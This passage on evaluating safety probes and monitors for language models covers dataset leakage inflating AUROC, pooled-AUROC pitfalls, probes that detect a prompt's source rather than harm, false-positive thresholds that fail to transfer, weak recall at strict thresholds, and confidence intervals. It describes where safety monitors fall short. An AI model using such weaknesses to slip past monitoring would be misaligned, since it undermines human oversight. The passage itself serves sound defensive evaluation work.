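Tests can overstate how well a trained score works when the test prompts come from the same datasets as the training data. The cross-dataset failures that Wang and colleagues found came from probes trained on one safe and one harmful collection. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tested whether training on many collections solves the problem, using 18 datasets with 105,000 prompts. When each test fold contained prompts from the same datasets as the training data, logistic regression on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996. When Fomin left out one dataset at a time, trained on the rest and pooled the scores of the left-out prompts, the AUROC was 0.912. Across the four models tested, the gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

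Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so any feature that identifies one of these datasets also predicts the label. Such features are easy to find: a classifier could identify a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time. Accuracy also fell from 94.5% to 69.1% on a dataset with equal numbers of both classes when it was left out of training, so single-class datasets don't fully explain the problem. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, and none closed the gap. Deleting the directions that best identify the dataset slightly reduced accuracy, which suggests that these directions overlap with the ones that identify attacks.

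Leaving out datasets can also change which method performs best. A small neural network fell to 0.841, well below logistic regression, seemingly because its extra flexibility led it to fit the particular datasets too closely. A Mahalanobis method with no training was also 5.8 points less accurate than logistic regression.

A single AUROC over pooled datasets needs careful interpretation because it also compares unsafe inputs from one dataset with normal inputs from another. Suppose three equally common tasks each contain as many unsafe inputs as normal ones. Score A ranks the inputs perfectly within each task but places all of task 3 above all of task 2, and all of task 2 above all of task 1. A random unsafe input and a random normal input come from the same task a third of the time. When they come from different tasks, A ranks them correctly half the time, so its pooled AUROC is ⅓ · 1 +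 ⅔ · ½ = 0.67. A score B with an AUROC of 0.71 on every pair of tasks, including each task paired with itself, would have a higher pooled AUROC than A despite ranking inputs worse within every task. This construction comes from Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*. Among 35 uncertainty scores on four question-answering tasks, they also found 66 comparisons in which one score had the higher AUROC within all four tasks but the lower AUROC under some mixture of them.

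An operator who applies one threshold to all traffic needs the AUROC pooled over a realistic mixture of tasks, while one who sets a threshold for each task needs a separate AUROC for each. AUROC can't be computed on a dataset with only one class, so David and Fomin compute it for each malicious dataset against one shared pool of harmless prompts.

The same leak can occur inside a dataset if related examples end up on both sides of the split. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) defines a unit for each dataset, such that examples in the same unit always stay on the same side. *CG-Probes* (2026), which uses questions from hospital patients, assigns whole clusters of topics to either training or testing. It also pairs each training question with a higher-graded one on the same topic, so that a probe cannot predict the grade by recognizing the topic, such as liver metastases or parking.

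### Testing on harmless text from a new source

A direct test for such shortcuts is to compute the AUROC between two collections of harmless text. A score that measures harm should give roughly 0.5, and a value far from 0.5 in either direction means that the score depends on something else that differs between the collections.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, ran this test on two linear probes for Vicuna-7B, an older open model:

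| Comparison | Early-layer probe | Middle-layer probe |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful and harmless prompts from one benchmark | 0.643 | 0.933 |
| Two harmless collections | 0.866 | 0.792 |

The early-layer probe separated the harmless collections from one another better than it separated harmful inputs from harmless ones, and Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that it is largely a topic detector. The collections may also differ in format or style, so "source detector" might be a safer description. The middle-layer probe detects harmful inputs, but it also responds strongly to their source.

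That second sensitivity leads to false alarms. Alotaibi and Ahmed set the middle-layer probe's threshold to block about 1% of a general collection of instructions, and the probe then blocked 26% of the benchmark's harmless prompts. Those prompts are a hard test because the benchmark's creators wrote them as counterparts to the harmful ones.

The problem also appears with ordinary traffic. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) set thresholds on Dolly, a curated collection of harmless instructions, and applied them to prompts from real users. The false-positive rate exceeded its target in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model. Thresholds set on one collection of real prompts transferred better to another, though not exactly. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a rule based on text similarity flagged none of the 192 legitimate replies used for calibration. On 192 replies to new kinds of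 legitimate request, it flagged 7.8% for one model and 35.9% for another. Chance cannot explain the increase, because a true rate above about 1.6% would be unlikely to produce zero flags in the 192 calibration replies.

Harmless text that shares its topic with harmful text makes the test harder still. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) compares harmful and harmless requests in 450 pairs, each matched by subject and similar in wording. Probes that ranked their original test data well did much worse on these pairs, and some harmful requests scored lower than their harmless partners.

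### Recall at a low false-positive rate

A scoring rule can have a high AUROC but poor recall at a strict threshold, so a comparison should report both. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.957 for monitors of language-model agents, but recall of only 64% at a threshold meant to keep false positives below 5%. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) reports both AUROC and recall at a 1% false-positive rate, and also tests its email-spam probes on text messages.

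Recall at such a strict threshold is noisy. With 250 normal test inputs, a 1% false-positive rate corresponds to two or three inputs, and a threshold whose true rate is 1% could flag none of them or six. He and colleagues therefore prefer the area under the curve on a logarithmic scale, computed between false-positive rates of 0.1% and 10%. It combines many strict thresholds, so it depends less on where any one of them falls. Estimating rates near 0.1% still requires thousands of normal inputs.

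### Intervals over seeds and samples

For a score near chance with n inputs per class, the standard error of the AUROC is about

1/√(6n).

That gives 0.05 for the 62 inputs per class left in Saghir's held-out toxic-chat data after matching, and 0.014 for the 872 per class in the Civil Comments test. The toxic-chat result of 0.457 is therefore compatible with chance. The Civil Comments result of 0.467 is closer to 0.5 but is not compatible with chance, because distinguishing 0.467 from 0.5 takes about 600 inputs per class.

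Results depend on the test inputs and also on a trained probe's random starting point or the normal examples used to fit a fixed score. When Saghir redrew the reference examples and the outliers 100 times, the AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.025 to 0.041, depending on the task. Changing only the random seed used for length matching had much less effect, so error bars from seeds alone would have understated the variation.

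When two scores are computed on the same inputs, the interval should be for the difference in their AUROCs, recomputed on each resample of those inputs. On the held-out toxic-chat data, the nine-feature distance had an AUROC 0.154 higher than nearest-neighbour distance on final-layer hidden states, with an interval from 0.060 to 0.237, so the difference is clear even with 62 inputs per class. But both AUROCs were below 0.5 (nearest-neighbour distance had 0.302), which means both scores tended to rank toxic conversations as more normal than harmless ones. Reporting only the difference would have hidden this.

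A confidence interval over inputs doesn't include the uncertainty from the choice of datasets, which usually matters more for a new threat. David and Fomin used nine malicious datasets. If a method improves on all nine, a two-sided signed-rank test can give a p-value no smaller than 2/2⁹, or about 0.004, and a single large loss raises the p-value considerably. They recommend reading the results one dataset at a time.
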